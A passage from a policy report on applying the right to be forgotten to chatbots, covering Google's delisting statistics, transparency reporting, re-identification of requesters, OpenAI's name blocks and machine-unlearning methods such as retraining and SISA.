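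A shared body's mistakes would also affect every chatbot. If it wrongly agreed to hide a surgeon's malpractice, patients would find nothing about it in any of them, whereas today one company might refuse the request. The body would also hold a central file of facts that people want to hide, which would attract thieves far more than any one company's list. Because the companies would fund the body, its members might hesitate to order anything expensive. A safer arrangement would let the body publish common criteria and decide appeals, while each company makes the first decisions.

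A regulator that decided every request first would have no product to protect and would have to answer to the courts. But the Irish and Italian figures suggest that it would quickly fall behind, and a false accusation could circulate for months while the accused person waited for a decision. Many people would also dislike a government office deciding what a chatbot may tell them about a politician.

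Regulators could still make the first decision in a few cases where the company has a conflict of interest. OpenAI apparently blocked the name of Guido Scorza, who sat on the board of the Garante, one of the company's regulators. Few people would trust OpenAI to weigh the public's interest in information about a regulator, or about someone suing the company, against the advantages of keeping that person happy.

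For ordinary requests, the most urgent improvement is to check the decisions that nobody appeals. An authority could examine a random sample of granted requests as well as the refusals that reach it through complaints. Suppose it reviewed 200 granted requests and found 20 where the block hid information the public should have. It could estimate that about 10% of all the company's blocks were wrong, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. It could also order the company to lift those 20 blocks and change the rule that produced them. Even an office as busy as Ireland's could manage 200 files.

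## Whether a request system can keep up

Google receives an average of more than 400 delisting requests a day. Between May 2014 and February 16, 2025, people sent it 1,728,375 requests to delist 6,809,234 links, according to Google's transparency report. By then Google had decided on about 5.9 million of the links and delisted 51.3% of those. The others were waiting for a review or more information from the requester. No chatbot company has handled requests for nearly as long, so Google's record is the best guide to how much work such companies may face.

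### Twelve years of requests

Demand has risen and fallen. Google publishes running totals for each week, and subtracting them gives approximate numbers for each year:

| Year | Requests | Links | Links per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 162,000 | 572,000 | 3.5 |
| 2018 | 124,000 | 572,000 | 4.6 |
| 2021 | 179,000 | 691,000 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | 149,000 | 569,000 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 177,000 | 814,000 | 4.6 |

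Growth has been faster since then. Google received 246,600 requests about 729,000 links from January to mid-October 2026, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita (*„Efekt Brzoski” działa. Polacy coraz częściej żądają wymazania z Google*, 2026). At that pace, Google would receive about 310,000 requests in 2026, three-quarters more than in 2024, though with fewer links per request.

Demand can change suddenly, as it did in Poland. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) put the country's total for 2025 at nearly 24,200 requests, up from 13,800 the year before. These appear to be links rather than requests, since Rzeczpospolita later reported about 23,400 links for the same year. The monthly number then rose from 1,159 links in July 2026 to 2,056 in September. Rzeczpospolita attributes the increase to Rafał Brzoska, who runs the parcel company InPost and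 campaigned against deepfake advertisements. Even with that increase, Poland was behind its 2025 pace in mid-October.

### Who asks, and for what

The most detailed study of these requests is *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, by Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019). They worked at Google and had access to every request from May 2014 to May 2019 that the company had finished reviewing, a total of 3.2 million links from 502,648 requesters. From January 2016, Google's reviewers also labelled each link by type of website, content and requester. Outsiders can't check the labels, because publishing the links would expose the people who wanted them hidden.

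Private individuals accounted for 84% of the links. Politicians and officials accounted for 3.5%, and Google delisted only 13% of theirs, compared with 77% for minors. It never delisted anything for a company, since the right belongs to people.

The content of the page made an even larger difference:

| Content of the page | Share of links | Delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Professional information | 23.9% | 20.7% |
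| Requester's name not on the page | 20.0% | 100% |
| Written by the requester | 9.2% | 34.4% |
| Crime | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Personal information, such as a home address | 7.7% | 96.8% |
| Political activity | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Sensitive information, such as health | 2.5% | 92.6% |
| Other | 16.3% | 70.4% |

These figures exclude faulty requests, which made up about a quarter of the total. Some people submitted the address of Facebook's home page when they meant one profile, and others listed pages that Google had never indexed.

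Google's decisions were most evenly split on crime reports, about half of which it delisted. In one case, a businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent in papers stating that he had been acquitted, and Google delisted 150 links. He later asked it to delist reports that he had been convicted of fabricating court documents about his acquittal. Reviewers rechecked his papers, found that they were forged, and restored all 150 links.

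### Eighty reviewers

Google doesn't say how long a review takes on average. Reviewing a page that shows a private person's home address might take a minute, while a page about a disputed fraud conviction might take an hour. If the average is ten minutes, an assumed figure, the 814,000 links from 2024 would take about 136,000 hours to review. That would require about 80 full-time reviewers, each working 1,700 hours a year. If the average is half an hour, Google would need about 240 reviewers.

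Google can afford 80 reviewers, and the study suggests that it was keeping up with requests. The median wait for a decision was 85 days in the first two months, when reviewers were still working out what the ruling meant. After January 2017, it was six days. Employing 80 reviewers would be a much heavier burden for a chatbot company with a few hundred employees.

Copyright owners report more links to Google in half a day than people seeking privacy reported in more than ten years. Copyright owners reported over five billion links in 2025, or more than 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Using Google's bulk data, Van der Sar found that the 2026 total had reached 5.25 billion by November 28 (*Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*). Reviewing five billion links in a year, at ten minutes each, would take about 490,000 reviewers.

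TorrentFreak infers that software approves most of these reports unless something looks wrong, though Google has said little about how it handles them. Software can do this because the reports usually require little judgment. When a publisher's agent lists pages on a site that distributes pirated books, nobody has to decide whether the public needs those copies or whether the books have become less relevant over time. Google removed about 54% of the links reported in 2025 and took no action on about 3%. Another 35% weren't in its index, so it put them on a list that keeps them from appearing later.

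This speed leads to errors. Some senders have reported Wikipedia entries, New York Times articles and government websites. Google usually catches such errors when the site has a large audience and a good reputation, but owners of small sites can't rely on that.

Copyright reports also show that when requests take almost no effort to send, many can be useless. Each month since May 2026, between 80% and 94% of the links that Pornhub's parent company reported weren't in Google's index. Delisting has had a milder version of this problem. Google's *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes* explains that automated systems had been submitting spam requests, which Google stopped counting in 2017. A reputation agency could do the same to a chatbot company by having software continually question the chatbot about a client and report every unflattering answer.

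### What changes with a chatbot

Once Google has delisted a link, it has little more to do. It can keep omitting the same web address from searches for the same name, even if it replaces the software that ranks its results.

A chatbot company can't finish a request in the same way, because one fact can be worded in countless ways. A user might ask in German or Turkish about the old conviction of Martin Weber, the bookkeeper, or ask which local bookkeepers to avoid. The company can test only a sample of these questions. It has to test again when it releases a new model, because a filter that worked on the old model's phrasing may miss the new one's.

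Weber also has more companies to deal with. Two requests would cover Google and Bing, but chatbots come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and the many smaller companies that build products on their models. Each company that receives his request has to weigh his conviction against the public interest separately.

A request system can't cover every copy of a model. Meta has published the weights of its LLaMA models, so anyone can download one and run it without a filter. If a company offers a copy as a public service, Weber can send the company a request, but only if he knows the service exists. The GDPR doesn't apply to a neighbour who runs a copy at home out of curiosity, because it excludes purely personal activity. Meta could change its next model, but it can't recall the copies that people already have.

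### What retesting would cost

Retesting appears to be affordable, based on a rough estimate. Suppose a chatbot company had received as many requests as Google, about 1.73 million, and tested each one with 100 prompts before every release, producing 173 million answers. If each prompt and answer together took 300 tokens, and a million tokens cost $2, the run would cost about $104,000. Having a second model check every answer for the suppressed fact might double that.

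Staff would cost more than computing. If the checking model flagged answers concerning 5% of the requesters, and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each requester, the reviews would take about 14,400 hours. At $40 an hour, they would cost $576,000.

Judging the requests would cost far more than either. At ten minutes for each of the 6.8 million links, it would take 1.13 million hours and cost about $45 million. Even if tokens cost ten times as much, one round of testing would cost less than a twentieth of what judging costs. Testing might cost more than judging for a company that released a model every week, but the company could test a sample each time and save the full run for major releases.

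Testing the model with a hundred prompts would still miss some rare failures, and it can't show whether the block on Weber's information is still justified. If he became treasurer of a charity, someone would have to reassess his case.

So the main burden is human judgement, and it multiplies with the number of providers. If ten companies each received Google's 2024 workload and reviewed it separately, they would need about 800 reviewers to make the same decisions ten times.

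### Letting software decide the easy cases

In the years that Bertram and colleagues studied, Google's reviewers decided every request without automation. Google's 2026 FAQ allows software to process some requests, and the study's figures suggest roughly how much a company could automate. Outcomes were nearly uniform within each of four kinds of content: personal information, sensitive information, political activity and pages without the requester's name. Together these made up about a third of the properly filed links.

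If software rejected the faulty requests and gave every link in those four categories the usual answer, about 400,000 of the 814,000 links from 2024 would still need human review, which would take 39 reviewers instead of 80. Based on the 2016–2019 figures, the software's answers would have differed from those of Google's reviewers on only 1.6% of the links in the four categories.

That error rate is probably too low, because human reviewers had already categorized each link. Software would have to categorize the links itself, and it might mistake a minister's undisclosed illness for an ordinary health matter. As with human decisions, hardly anyone would appeal a wrongful block.

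A chatbot company could start with home addresses and phone numbers, where a wrongful block does little harm. It could also automatically block an accusation when a search of the web and its own records finds no source for it, with a person checking a sample. Requests about crime and professional wrongdoing would still need reviewers, as would any request that depends on a document, since people can now easily forge a convincing record of acquittal.

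### Protecting people who haven't asked

A general rule can remove the need for a request, which is one reason to prefer the CNIL's advice to start with such rules. The history of delisting offers some evidence that this works. Requests about online directories, which list people's addresses and phone numbers, fell steeply after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Four out of five directories that had drawn requests before the GDPR drew none in the year after it took effect. Bertram and colleagues checked 500 of the most requested directories in that group and found only 54.6% still online. They think the GDPR probably explains this, though some of the sites may have been failing anyway.

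Newspapers' habits have a similar effect. German and French newspapers tend to leave people's names out of crime reports, while Italian and British ones print them more often. News sites accounted for 33% of the links people asked Google to delist in Italy and 26% in the UK, but only 12% in France and 10.5% in Germany. If a crime report doesn't name someone, that person has no reason to ask Google to delist it, and a model can learn less about them from it.

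A chatbot rule against giving out private people's home addresses would cover nearly all of the category in which Google granted 97% of requests. If a developer also removes such details from its training text, the protection extends to open-weight copies, which later requests can't change. But a general rule can't settle requests about crime reports, of which Google granted about half.

### One request for every company

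California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, is a model for reducing the number of forms. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to all the data brokers registered with the state, about 500 companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with. Brokers must start collecting the requests in August 2026, check for new ones at least every 45 days, and delete the matching records. A broker that fails to do so faces a fine of $200 per request per day.

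The platform gives brokers codes, called hashes, in place of readable names and email addresses. The same input always produces the same code, so a broker can convert its own records the same way and delete the ones that match. This partly addresses the worry that a central list of requesters would attract thieves, although someone who suspects that a person is on the list could compute that person's code and check.

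The platform works because brokers keep records and have to make almost no judgments about deletion requests. The right to deletion also excludes much publicly available information, the subject of most disputes about chatbots. A chatbot company could match a hashed name against the names in its answers, but it couldn't match a hashed conviction, because every rewording would produce a different hash. It would have to store a readable description of the conviction or block the name entirely.

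A European version for chatbots would suit addresses, phone numbers and other details that the companies will suppress anyway. For a conviction, it would spare Weber several forms, but each company would still have to judge the request. It might even add to their work, because a person who now writes only to OpenAI would reach all of them with one click. The companies could avoid repeating the work only by sharing decisions, and then one mistake would affect every product.

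A block that applies to every search can remove too much. A publisher can tell search engines not to crawl certain pages, which removes them from results for any search words. One popular Italian news site had done this for roughly 20% of the links that people asked Google to delist, including links to articles that Google had decided to keep listed in the public interest.

### Who never asks

About one person in a thousand in the eligible countries sent Google a request in the first five years, though a law firm may have filed for many clients. The number of links people asked Google to delist ranged from three to 20 per thousand internet users, with 12 in France and about seven in Germany and the UK. Differences in newspapers, directories and public records explain some of this variation. Poland's jump in requests in September 2026 suggests that publicity also matters, because most of the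 Poles who asked that month probably had the same right in July.

A few requesters account for much of the system's use. The 1,000 most active, mostly law firms and reputation agencies, submitted 16.3% of the links and obtained 23.4% of the delistings. These figures imply that Google delisted about 64% of the links they submitted and 41% of everyone else's. Professionals file fewer faulty requests and know which cases to avoid, so the gap doesn't prove that Google favours them. But people who can't afford their help get less from the same right. The concentration appears to have lasted. Google says that 1% of requesters account for about 20% of the links, or 1.4 million. It dates this figure to January 2018, but 1.4 million is about 20% of the 2025 total.

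Chatbots will probably widen the gap. People often search for their own names and see the same links an employer would. To find out what chatbots tell other people about them, they may have to ask many questions on several products, which a reputation agency can automate.

People who make requests may also put those who don't at a disadvantage. Suppose two people with the same spent conviction apply for a job, and only one has had it suppressed. An employer who asks a chatbot about both will read about one conviction and may assume the other applicant has a clean record. The applicant who made the request did nothing wrong, and refusing it wouldn't have helped the other. Some requests also help other people, as Costeja's did by leading to the ruling that let people across the EU request delisting.

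A chatbot company can reduce the unfairness by looking at which requests it grants. If it grants nearly every request of a certain kind, it should make a rule that protects people without their having to ask. By 2019, Google's reviewers were agreeing to hide 97% of the pages with personal contact details, so a chatbot company has no good reason to make each person request that protection. There is no such pattern to copy for old convictions, and people who don't know about the request form will go without protection.

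## What is reported to the public and to publishers

Hardly anyone appeals when a company agrees to hide information, so outsiders depend on what the company reports. Google publishes a regularly updated report on delisting, and the public now gets more detail than it did in 2014. For nearly ten years, Google also told publishers which of their pages it had delisted, but it now gives them almost no detail.

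### What Google's report contains

Google opens its report with running totals of requests and links, followed by the share of reviewed links it delisted. It then breaks the requests down by type of requester and charts how often it delists each type of website and content, using labels its reviewers have added since January 2016. By February 2025, private individuals had made 90.7% of the labelled requests, minors 3.9%, and politicians and government officials 1.8%.

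Google also names the ten domains with the most delisted links. The Swedish site mrkoll.se comes first, with 57,541 links delisted out of 77,213 requested. Facebook's main site is second, with 50,201 out of 119,319. Four of the ten are Swedish, and none is a newspaper. The ten domains together account for about a tenth of all delisted links, so readers learn little about where the rest were.

The report also includes anonymised cases. In one from Croatia, a family asked Google to delist a 2003 article about their living conditions. Google agreed because the article was old and of little public interest. In another, a Bulgarian politician objected to 11 pages from 2012 about allegedly illegal professional practice. The pages included details of the politician's sexual orientation, which the politician had already made public in a book. Google kept all 11 pages in its results because of the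 politician's current public role. The report leaves out the politician's name, but a Bulgarian journalist could probably work it out from these details.

The cases Google publishes show its reasoning better than percentages can, but Google chooses which ones to include. It lists common reasons for refusing a request without saying how often each one applied. Crime is a single category, so readers can't tell whether Google treats a report of shoplifting differently from a report of rape. Google also doesn't report how many of its decisions authorities and courts overturned, or how many links it restored after a publisher objected.

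Readers also have to trust that Google counts correctly. In December 2019, Google found an error and cut its totals by 65,063 links and 4,056 requests. That was only about 2% of the links, but outsiders didn't have the data to find the mistake.

### Eighty academics and some hidden figures

At first, Google published only totals and examples. In May 2015, Ellen Goodman of Rutgers University and Julia Powles of the University of Cambridge organised an open letter from 80 academics (Governance Across Borders, 2015). The academics asked for aggregate data on how Google was handling more than 250,000 requests. One signatory, writing for the Information Law and Policy Centre (2015), explained that the signatories disagreed about whether *Google Spain* was a good ruling but all wanted Google to be more open about how it applied the ruling.

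In their letter, quoted in Global Legal Post's *Law professors write to Google over right to be forgotten*, the academics complained that "beyond anecdote, we know very little" about what Google was delisting. They argued that the public should be able to see how a company uses its power over information, and that a debate without facts helped nobody. They added that how Google applied the ruling would affect the future of the right to be forgotten in Europe and elsewhere.

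Two months later, The Guardian published some of these facts without Google's help. According to Online Journalism Blog's *How one journalist found hidden code in a Google report*, the journalist Sylvia Tippmann had been working on ways for Google to improve its process when she found figures in the source code of archived versions of the transparency report. Google apparently hadn't meant to publish them.

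The leaked figures covered nearly 220,000 requests, more than three-quarters of the total at the time, according to Benton Institute's *Google accidentally reveals data on 'right to be forgotten' requests*. Over 95% came from ordinary members of the public. Google had granted nearly half of the requests about private and personal information, but less than a quarter of those about political and public figures (CIO's *Most Google de-listing requests are from everyday folk, leaked data shows*). A Google spokesman told reporters that the data came from a test of how to categorise requests.

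EPIC, an American privacy group, argued in *Leaked Google Data* (2015) that the figures undercut sensational accounts of the right. The figures did show that politicians and criminals were not the main users. But in the later study by Bertram and colleagues, crime and professional wrongdoing made up about 17% of the properly filed links. Requests may have changed after March 2015, or Google's test may have counted some of those cases as private information. The two sources also differ in whether they count requests or links, and one request can list many links.

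The episode supported a complaint by Stefan Kulk, a Dutch researcher on search engine liability. In Utrecht University's *Google accidentally reveals data on 'right to be forgotten' requests*, he said that Google could overdramatise the right or play it down because the public knew so little about the cases. Google began publishing its own breakdowns in February 2018, nearly three years after the open letter. In *Updating our "right to be forgotten" Transparency Report*, it also announced a draft research paper, an early version of the study by Bertram and colleagues.

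### Eighty requesters found by searching

Google's early notices gave publishers the address of each delisted page but not the requester's name. Some British news organisations thought the public should know what Google was hiding, so they published lists of the links. By December 2015, the BBC, the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and the Guardian had published 283 of them, including 167 on the BBC's list.

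In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media* (2016), Xue, Magno and colleagues used those lists to test whether a stranger could identify the requesters. Google hides a delisted page only from searches that include the requester's name, so they searched Google's UK site for each name in an article together with the article's title. If the article appeared, they could rule that person out, and if it was missing, that person was probably the requester.

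Suppose the article about the theft by Martin Weber, the bookkeeper, also names the chair of the sports club. The article appears in a search for its title and the chair's name, but not in a search for its title and Weber's name. A reader who runs both searches learns that Weber asked Google to hide the article.

The articles averaged about two names each, so the test took little work. The test identified 80 requesters, who accounted for 103 of the 283 links, or 36%. Xue and colleagues checked each result on google.com, where Google did not yet apply delistings, and the missing article appeared every time. They think most of the other requesters were people the articles didn't name.

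They also showed that an attacker doesn't need a notice or a published list. They collected 85,123 articles from the website of the Spanish newspaper El Mundo by searching for 37 words related to crime and investigations. They narrowed these to 4,164 and searched Google for 6,410 combinations of an article and a name. This uncovered two articles whose delisting nobody had made public, along with the people who had probably requested it.

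On this basis, Xue and colleagues estimated that an attacker could find 30% to 40% of delisted media links across the EU. That figure is a conjecture that assumes the British links are typical and the attacker can get around Google's limits on automated searches. The method would be much harder to use on Facebook, where about 13,000 delisted links were scattered among more than a billion profiles in May 2016.

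The published lists do not seem to have drawn much attention to most of the requesters. Between the two months before publication and the two months after, Twitter mentions rose for 20 of the 44 requesters for whom the researchers had data, and Google searches rose for 10 of 22. The effect might have been stronger if the newspapers had published the requesters' names rather than just links.

Google could prevent this kind of attack by hiding a delisted article from every search, but that would also hide it from people with no interest in the requester. Many defenders of free expression accept delisting because the block is narrow, but its narrowness also lets strangers detect it. Xue and colleagues recommended that Google stop notifying publishers. They also warned that if Google explained its decisions in more detail, as other academics had asked, attackers might find it easier to identify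 requesters.

### How publishers lost the address

Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, reached a similar conclusion about the notices in March 2020. Its decision, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2020), fined Google 75 million kronor (about €7 million), partly for failing to delist two links properly. The authority also ordered Google to stop notifying publishers about delistings that affect searches from Sweden, unless the requester asks it to.

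Google argued that a notice containing only a web address was not personal data. The authority replied that a publisher could identify the requester by searching for each name on the page, the method Xue and colleagues had used.

Google also argued that a notice might persuade the publisher to take down the original page, which would help the requester. But in one of the cases the authority examined, a website had republished the same content at a new address, and it appeared in Google's results again.

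Google's strongest argument was that publishers could help it correct wrong decisions. The authority answered that Google sends the notice after deciding, and that a publisher can't judge the decision without knowing what the requester argued. This reply is less convincing, because an editor can tell Google about a new fact, such as the requester's run for mayor, without seeing the request.

The authority was also concerned that notices to publishers could discourage people from using their rights. To submit Google's form, requesters had to accept that Google might inform the publisher. Someone who wanted to hide an article from an employer might not want to remind a newspaper about it.

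In November 2020, the Stockholm Administrative Court reduced the total fine to 52 million kronor but left the 50 million for the notices unchanged, according to Edvardsen's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*. A court of appeal also ruled against Google, and Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear the case in December 2022. The final fine was 50 million kronor, according to MLex's *Google's Swedish GDPR fine becomes final after appeal fails at top court* (2022).

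The change became public in February 2024. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024) reported that the notices no longer included web addresses, so a publisher learned only that Google had delisted something. Google applied the change everywhere, although the Swedish order covered only searches from Sweden. Google told The Guardian that it had disagreed with the decision, but that it was binding and confirmed regulators' guidance for the whole EU. The Article 29 Working Party had already found in 2014 that the notices had no legal basis.

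In June 2026, the EDPB advised search engines that they generally don't need to tell the source website about a delisting. This leaves room for exceptions, but Google has little reason to look for them after losing in Sweden.

Techdirt's *Thanks To Swedish Court Ruling, Google No Longer Notifying Publishers* argues that publishers were the only real check on bogus requests because they could expose them. This overstates their role, since Google's own reviewers caught the businessman who forged his acquittal. But a newspaper that had covered his trial might have spotted the forgery before Google delisted 150 links. Google still lets site owners ask for a second review, but an editor who doesn't know which article was delisted can hardly use that option.

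Google could instead contact the publisher before deciding a difficult case, as the Advocate General in *TU and RE* wanted search engines to do where possible. That would address the Swedish authority's point about timing, but it would still reveal to the publisher that someone had complained. Google could limit such disclosures by asking only when the facts are in dispute and the publisher is likely to know the answer.

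### When a refusal gives a person away

Finding a delisted link takes patience, but anyone who typed "David Mayer" into ChatGPT in late 2024 could see from the error message that OpenAI had blocked the name. 404 Media reported that even asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the error.

Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard law professor whose name was also blocked, described his case in *The Words That Stop ChatGPT in Its Tracks*, an essay published in The Atlantic on December 17, 2024. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, reprinted it. When Zittrain asked ChatGPT who founded the centre, it named two of his colleagues and left him out. When he pressed for more, the answer stopped. ChatGPT could, however, write his name with his middle initial.

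OpenAI told Zittrain that it blocked a "tiny number" of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the person. Zittrain had never complained. Around 2023, the company had spot-checked a few professors, and ChatGPT's answers about him were apparently bad enough for OpenAI to add him to the list. People who saw the error could easily have assumed that he had something to hide. A conspicuous block can also expose a person who did make a request.

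A quieter block is harder to notice, but people can still detect it by comparing products. OpenAI's service for software developers, where Ars Technica got no errors from the blocked names, could have served as the comparison, as google.com did in the 2016 study. Another company's chatbot could also serve. If both chatbots find the article about Weber but only ChatGPT omits his conviction, OpenAI may have blocked it. The difference could also be chance, since chatbots leave out facts for many other reasons.

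A company can make a block less revealing by having the chatbot respond as if it had found nothing about the person. But this could mislead the user. If a sports club asks whether Weber has ever been convicted of theft and the chatbot answers that it found no record, the club may conclude that Weber has no convictions. It would be better for the chatbot to say that it doesn't provide information about private individuals' criminal records, but it would have to say this about every private individual, including those who have never been convicted. Otherwise, the answer would reveal who has a block.

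If a chatbot only warned users that an answer might be incomplete when it had withheld something, each warning would reveal that someone had requested suppression. Showing the warning with every answer about a named private person would tell users about the practice without revealing whom it protected.

### Zittrain's proposal and the Lumen archive

Companies shape what their models say through further training, hidden instructions and filters, and usually don't disclose the individual changes. This concerned Zittrain more than the treatment of his own name. He argued that companies should disclose the changes because they can involve social and moral judgements as well as technical ones. He also wanted "an independent record of the choices being made" and a more public process for deciding how to shape models' answers. He wrote that companies could add safeguards to stop people from misusing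 the disclosures.

Zittrain's example of such a record was Lumen, a Berkman Klein Center database that collects changes Google makes to Search because of legal demands. It is updated almost in real time and covers copyright and some other kinds of demand. When Zittrain wrote, it did not yet cover privacy, "given the complications there".

Xue and colleagues demonstrated those complications. A film studio loses little if a researcher can read its demand to remove a pirated copy. If Weber's request appeared in the same archive, anyone who searched for his name would find the conviction and learn that he had tried to hide it. But without his name and the details, a researcher couldn't tell whether the company had made the right decision.

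An archive could record only the month, type of information, reason and scope of each block. Each entry would have a random code that the company could use to find the full file if a regulator wanted to inspect it. A random code would be safer than a hash of the person's name. The archive would still provide the independent record Zittrain wants, and a company couldn't quietly drop an embarrassing block from its statistics later.

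Chatbot companies have published more about how to make a request than about what they have suppressed. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all offer instructions, and OpenAI also lists the factors it considers. This information helps a person like Weber file a request but doesn't show how a company treats requests in practice. When a professor asked, OpenAI said it had blocked a "tiny number" of names, but that doesn't include narrower blocks. OpenAI must also send Canada's privacy regulators quarterly reports on the commitments it made to them.

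### A report for chatbot companies

A chatbot company could start with the categories in Google's report, but it would need several others, because a block on generated text can cover anything from one fact to everything about a person, and the company may impose it without anyone requesting it.

| Field | What it shows | Whom it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received, granted, partly granted, refused and pending, by country | Demand, and how strict the company is | A requester in a country with very few requests |
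| Type of requester | Whether politicians and other prominent people get information hidden | An official whose complaint is already in the news |
| Type of information, with the outcome for each | How the company weighs health, crime, professional conduct and so on | A requester in a very small category |
| Source of the statement: training, retrieval, fabrication or unknown | Whether blocks hide real information or stop errors | Almost nobody |
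| Reason for the block: request, court, regulator or the company's own decision | How often the company acts without being asked | A person in a well-known lawsuit |
| Breadth: one fact, one page or a whole name | How much the public loses | Nobody, if the company gives only counts |
| Countries where the block applies | Whether one country's law affects users elsewhere | Almost nobody |
| Decisions by software and by people, time taken, and reversals | How carefully the company decides | Almost nobody |
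| Test results | How often blocks fail or stop harmless answers | The requester, if the company publishes its test prompts |
| Pages excluded from retrieval, by website | Which publishers lose readers | People named on a small website |
| Anonymised cases | How the company applies its criteria | A requester with an unusual story |
| Full record of each block | Whether a particular decision was right | The requester |

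Every field except the last could be public, with some precautions. The fields on source and breadth would add the most to what Google reports. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 blocks. At the first, 900 stop fabricated statements and none covers a whole name. At the second, 900 hide accurate information and 200 cover a whole name. A report with only totals would make the companies look the same, although the second withholds far more from the public. If OpenAI had published a count of whole-name blocks in 2023, the public would have learned about its filter long before users discovered it by accident.

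When the company does not know where a statement came from, it should report the source as unknown, because it may otherwise be tempted to count every awkward case as a fabrication. A large "unknown" category would suggest to a regulator that reviewers were blocking statements without looking for a source.

Small counts can reveal who made a request. If a company reports one granted request from a politician in Luxembourg, local journalists may be able to guess who it was. Hiding counts below ten would help only if readers couldn't calculate them from the other figures. If the company reports 60 requests from Luxembourg, 59 of them from private individuals, and hides the number made by politicians, readers can subtract to find that it is one. The company would have to hide a second number or combine Luxembourg with other countries.

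Frequent updates create a similar risk. Google's weekly totals are safe because they cover hundreds of thousands of requests, but a weekly total for politicians in one small country would not be. If it rose from 11 to 12 just after a minister complained publicly about ChatGPT, readers would infer that the minister had made a request. Quarterly figures would be enough for large countries, and annual figures for small ones.

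The company should wait before publishing an anonymised case and leave out details that played no part in the decision. In the Bulgarian case, Google could have explained that a serving politician had already made the sensitive information public, without mentioning a book or what the information was. The company could also let the requester read the text first, since the requester is more likely to notice details that a neighbour would recognise.

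Publishers could get back some of what they lost in 2024. A company that has excluded at least ten of a newspaper's pages from retrieval could tell the newspaper how many pages it excluded and what types of information were involved, without giving the pages' addresses. An editor couldn't contest a particular block, but could see whether the paper's crime reports were being excluded unusually often and ask the regulator to investigate. A website with three pages would get no figures, because its owner could quickly test every name on them to identify the person involved.

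The full records should stay with the company, which needs them to operate the blocks. A regulator could inspect them there, and so could academics under a confidentiality agreement. The academics would publish only combined results, much as Bertram and colleagues did from inside Google, but outside researchers would be freer to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

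## Removing a person from the weights

A filter needs a record of the fact it is hiding, and it can miss a new wording of that fact. Unlearning would avoid both problems if it worked, because the model would no longer contain the fact.

### What counts as removal

Let D be all the data a company used to train its model, and let F, the forget set, be the part it wants to remove. For Martin Weber, the bookkeeper with the spent conviction, F might be the newspaper article about the theft and any copies. The ideal result is the model the company would have if it had trained on D without F.

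Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. A definition therefore has to compare the range of models that each procedure could produce and how likely each one is. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call removal exact if these two procedures have the same distribution of results:

Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(D without F)

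Removal is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a set tolerance. One common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible outcomes, it requires

P(unlearned model gives S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model gives S) + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is zero, and the retrained model would call Weber a thief in 1% of its answers. The unlearned model may then do so in at most about 1.1% of answers, but it must also do so in at least about 0.9%.

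The lower limit follows from the goal, which is to match the retrained model rather than to stop the product from answering. A model that refuses every question about Weber would pass any test that only checks whether it mentions the conviction, but it would differ from a retrained model, which might guess or describe another Martin Weber.

A retrained model can also state the fact when no document in its training data does. Suppose a second article says that the sports club's bookkeeper was convicted, without naming anyone, and an old club newsletter names Weber as the bookkeeper. A model trained on both could infer that Weber was convicted. Retrieval could also find the original article when a user asks, or the user could paste it into the prompt. If the model fabricated the accusation, F is empty.

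Even when there is something to remove, someone has to decide what belongs in the forget set F. Yoon and colleagues point out that a request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films. Staufer designed the WikiMem test partly to help developers build forget sets, since most unlearning methods assume they already exist. Weber wants the model to lose one fact and keep the rest, which is a narrower request than most of the research considers.

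### Retraining all or part of a model

Retraining from scratch gives the strongest guarantee, because documents the company leaves out cannot affect the new weights. It also does little harm to the model's performance, since one article is a tiny share of the billions of pages used in training. But each removal requires a full training run. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that a company could save up requests and remove many people's data in the same run. If the company already planned to train a new model, it would pay little extra beyond the cost of finding the documents, but requesters would have to wait for that model.

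A company might save some of that work by going back to a copy of the model from just before it first saw the data. Abdullah X (2025) tested this in *Unlearning at Scale* by recording every step of a training run and replaying it with the unwanted examples blanked out. In one test with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, X removed 1,013 of 20,256 records. All 2.8 billion weights in the resulting model matched those from a separate run of the same procedure.

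The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run, so it saved almost nothing. The company has to replay everything from the first removed record onward. If m records lie at random positions in the training order, they divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, so the replay covers m/(m + 1) of the run on average. That is half the run for one article, 95% for 20, and 99.9% if a thousand people each ask for the removal of one article. The method also needs detailed logs from the original training, so it can't help with a model whose developer didn't keep them.

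In SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. When a deletion request arrives, the developer retrains only the models trained on the data to be removed. The guarantee of removal is as strong as with full retraining.

SISA works best when each person's data are in one place. With the training data split into 100 parts, removing one article means retraining one model. If a person appears in 20 documents scattered at random, the developer has to retrain about 18 models, and for someone in 300 documents, about 95. Splitting also weakens the models before anyone makes a request, because each learns from only 1% of the text. That may be acceptable for a program that sorts photographs, but a language model needs a lot of text to write well. Some later systems split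 only the data for small add-on components, which doesn't cover whatever the main model learned in its original training. Bogen and colleagues add that developers can't apply such methods afterward to a model like Meta's Llama 3 405B, because its training didn't separate the data.

### Changing a finished model

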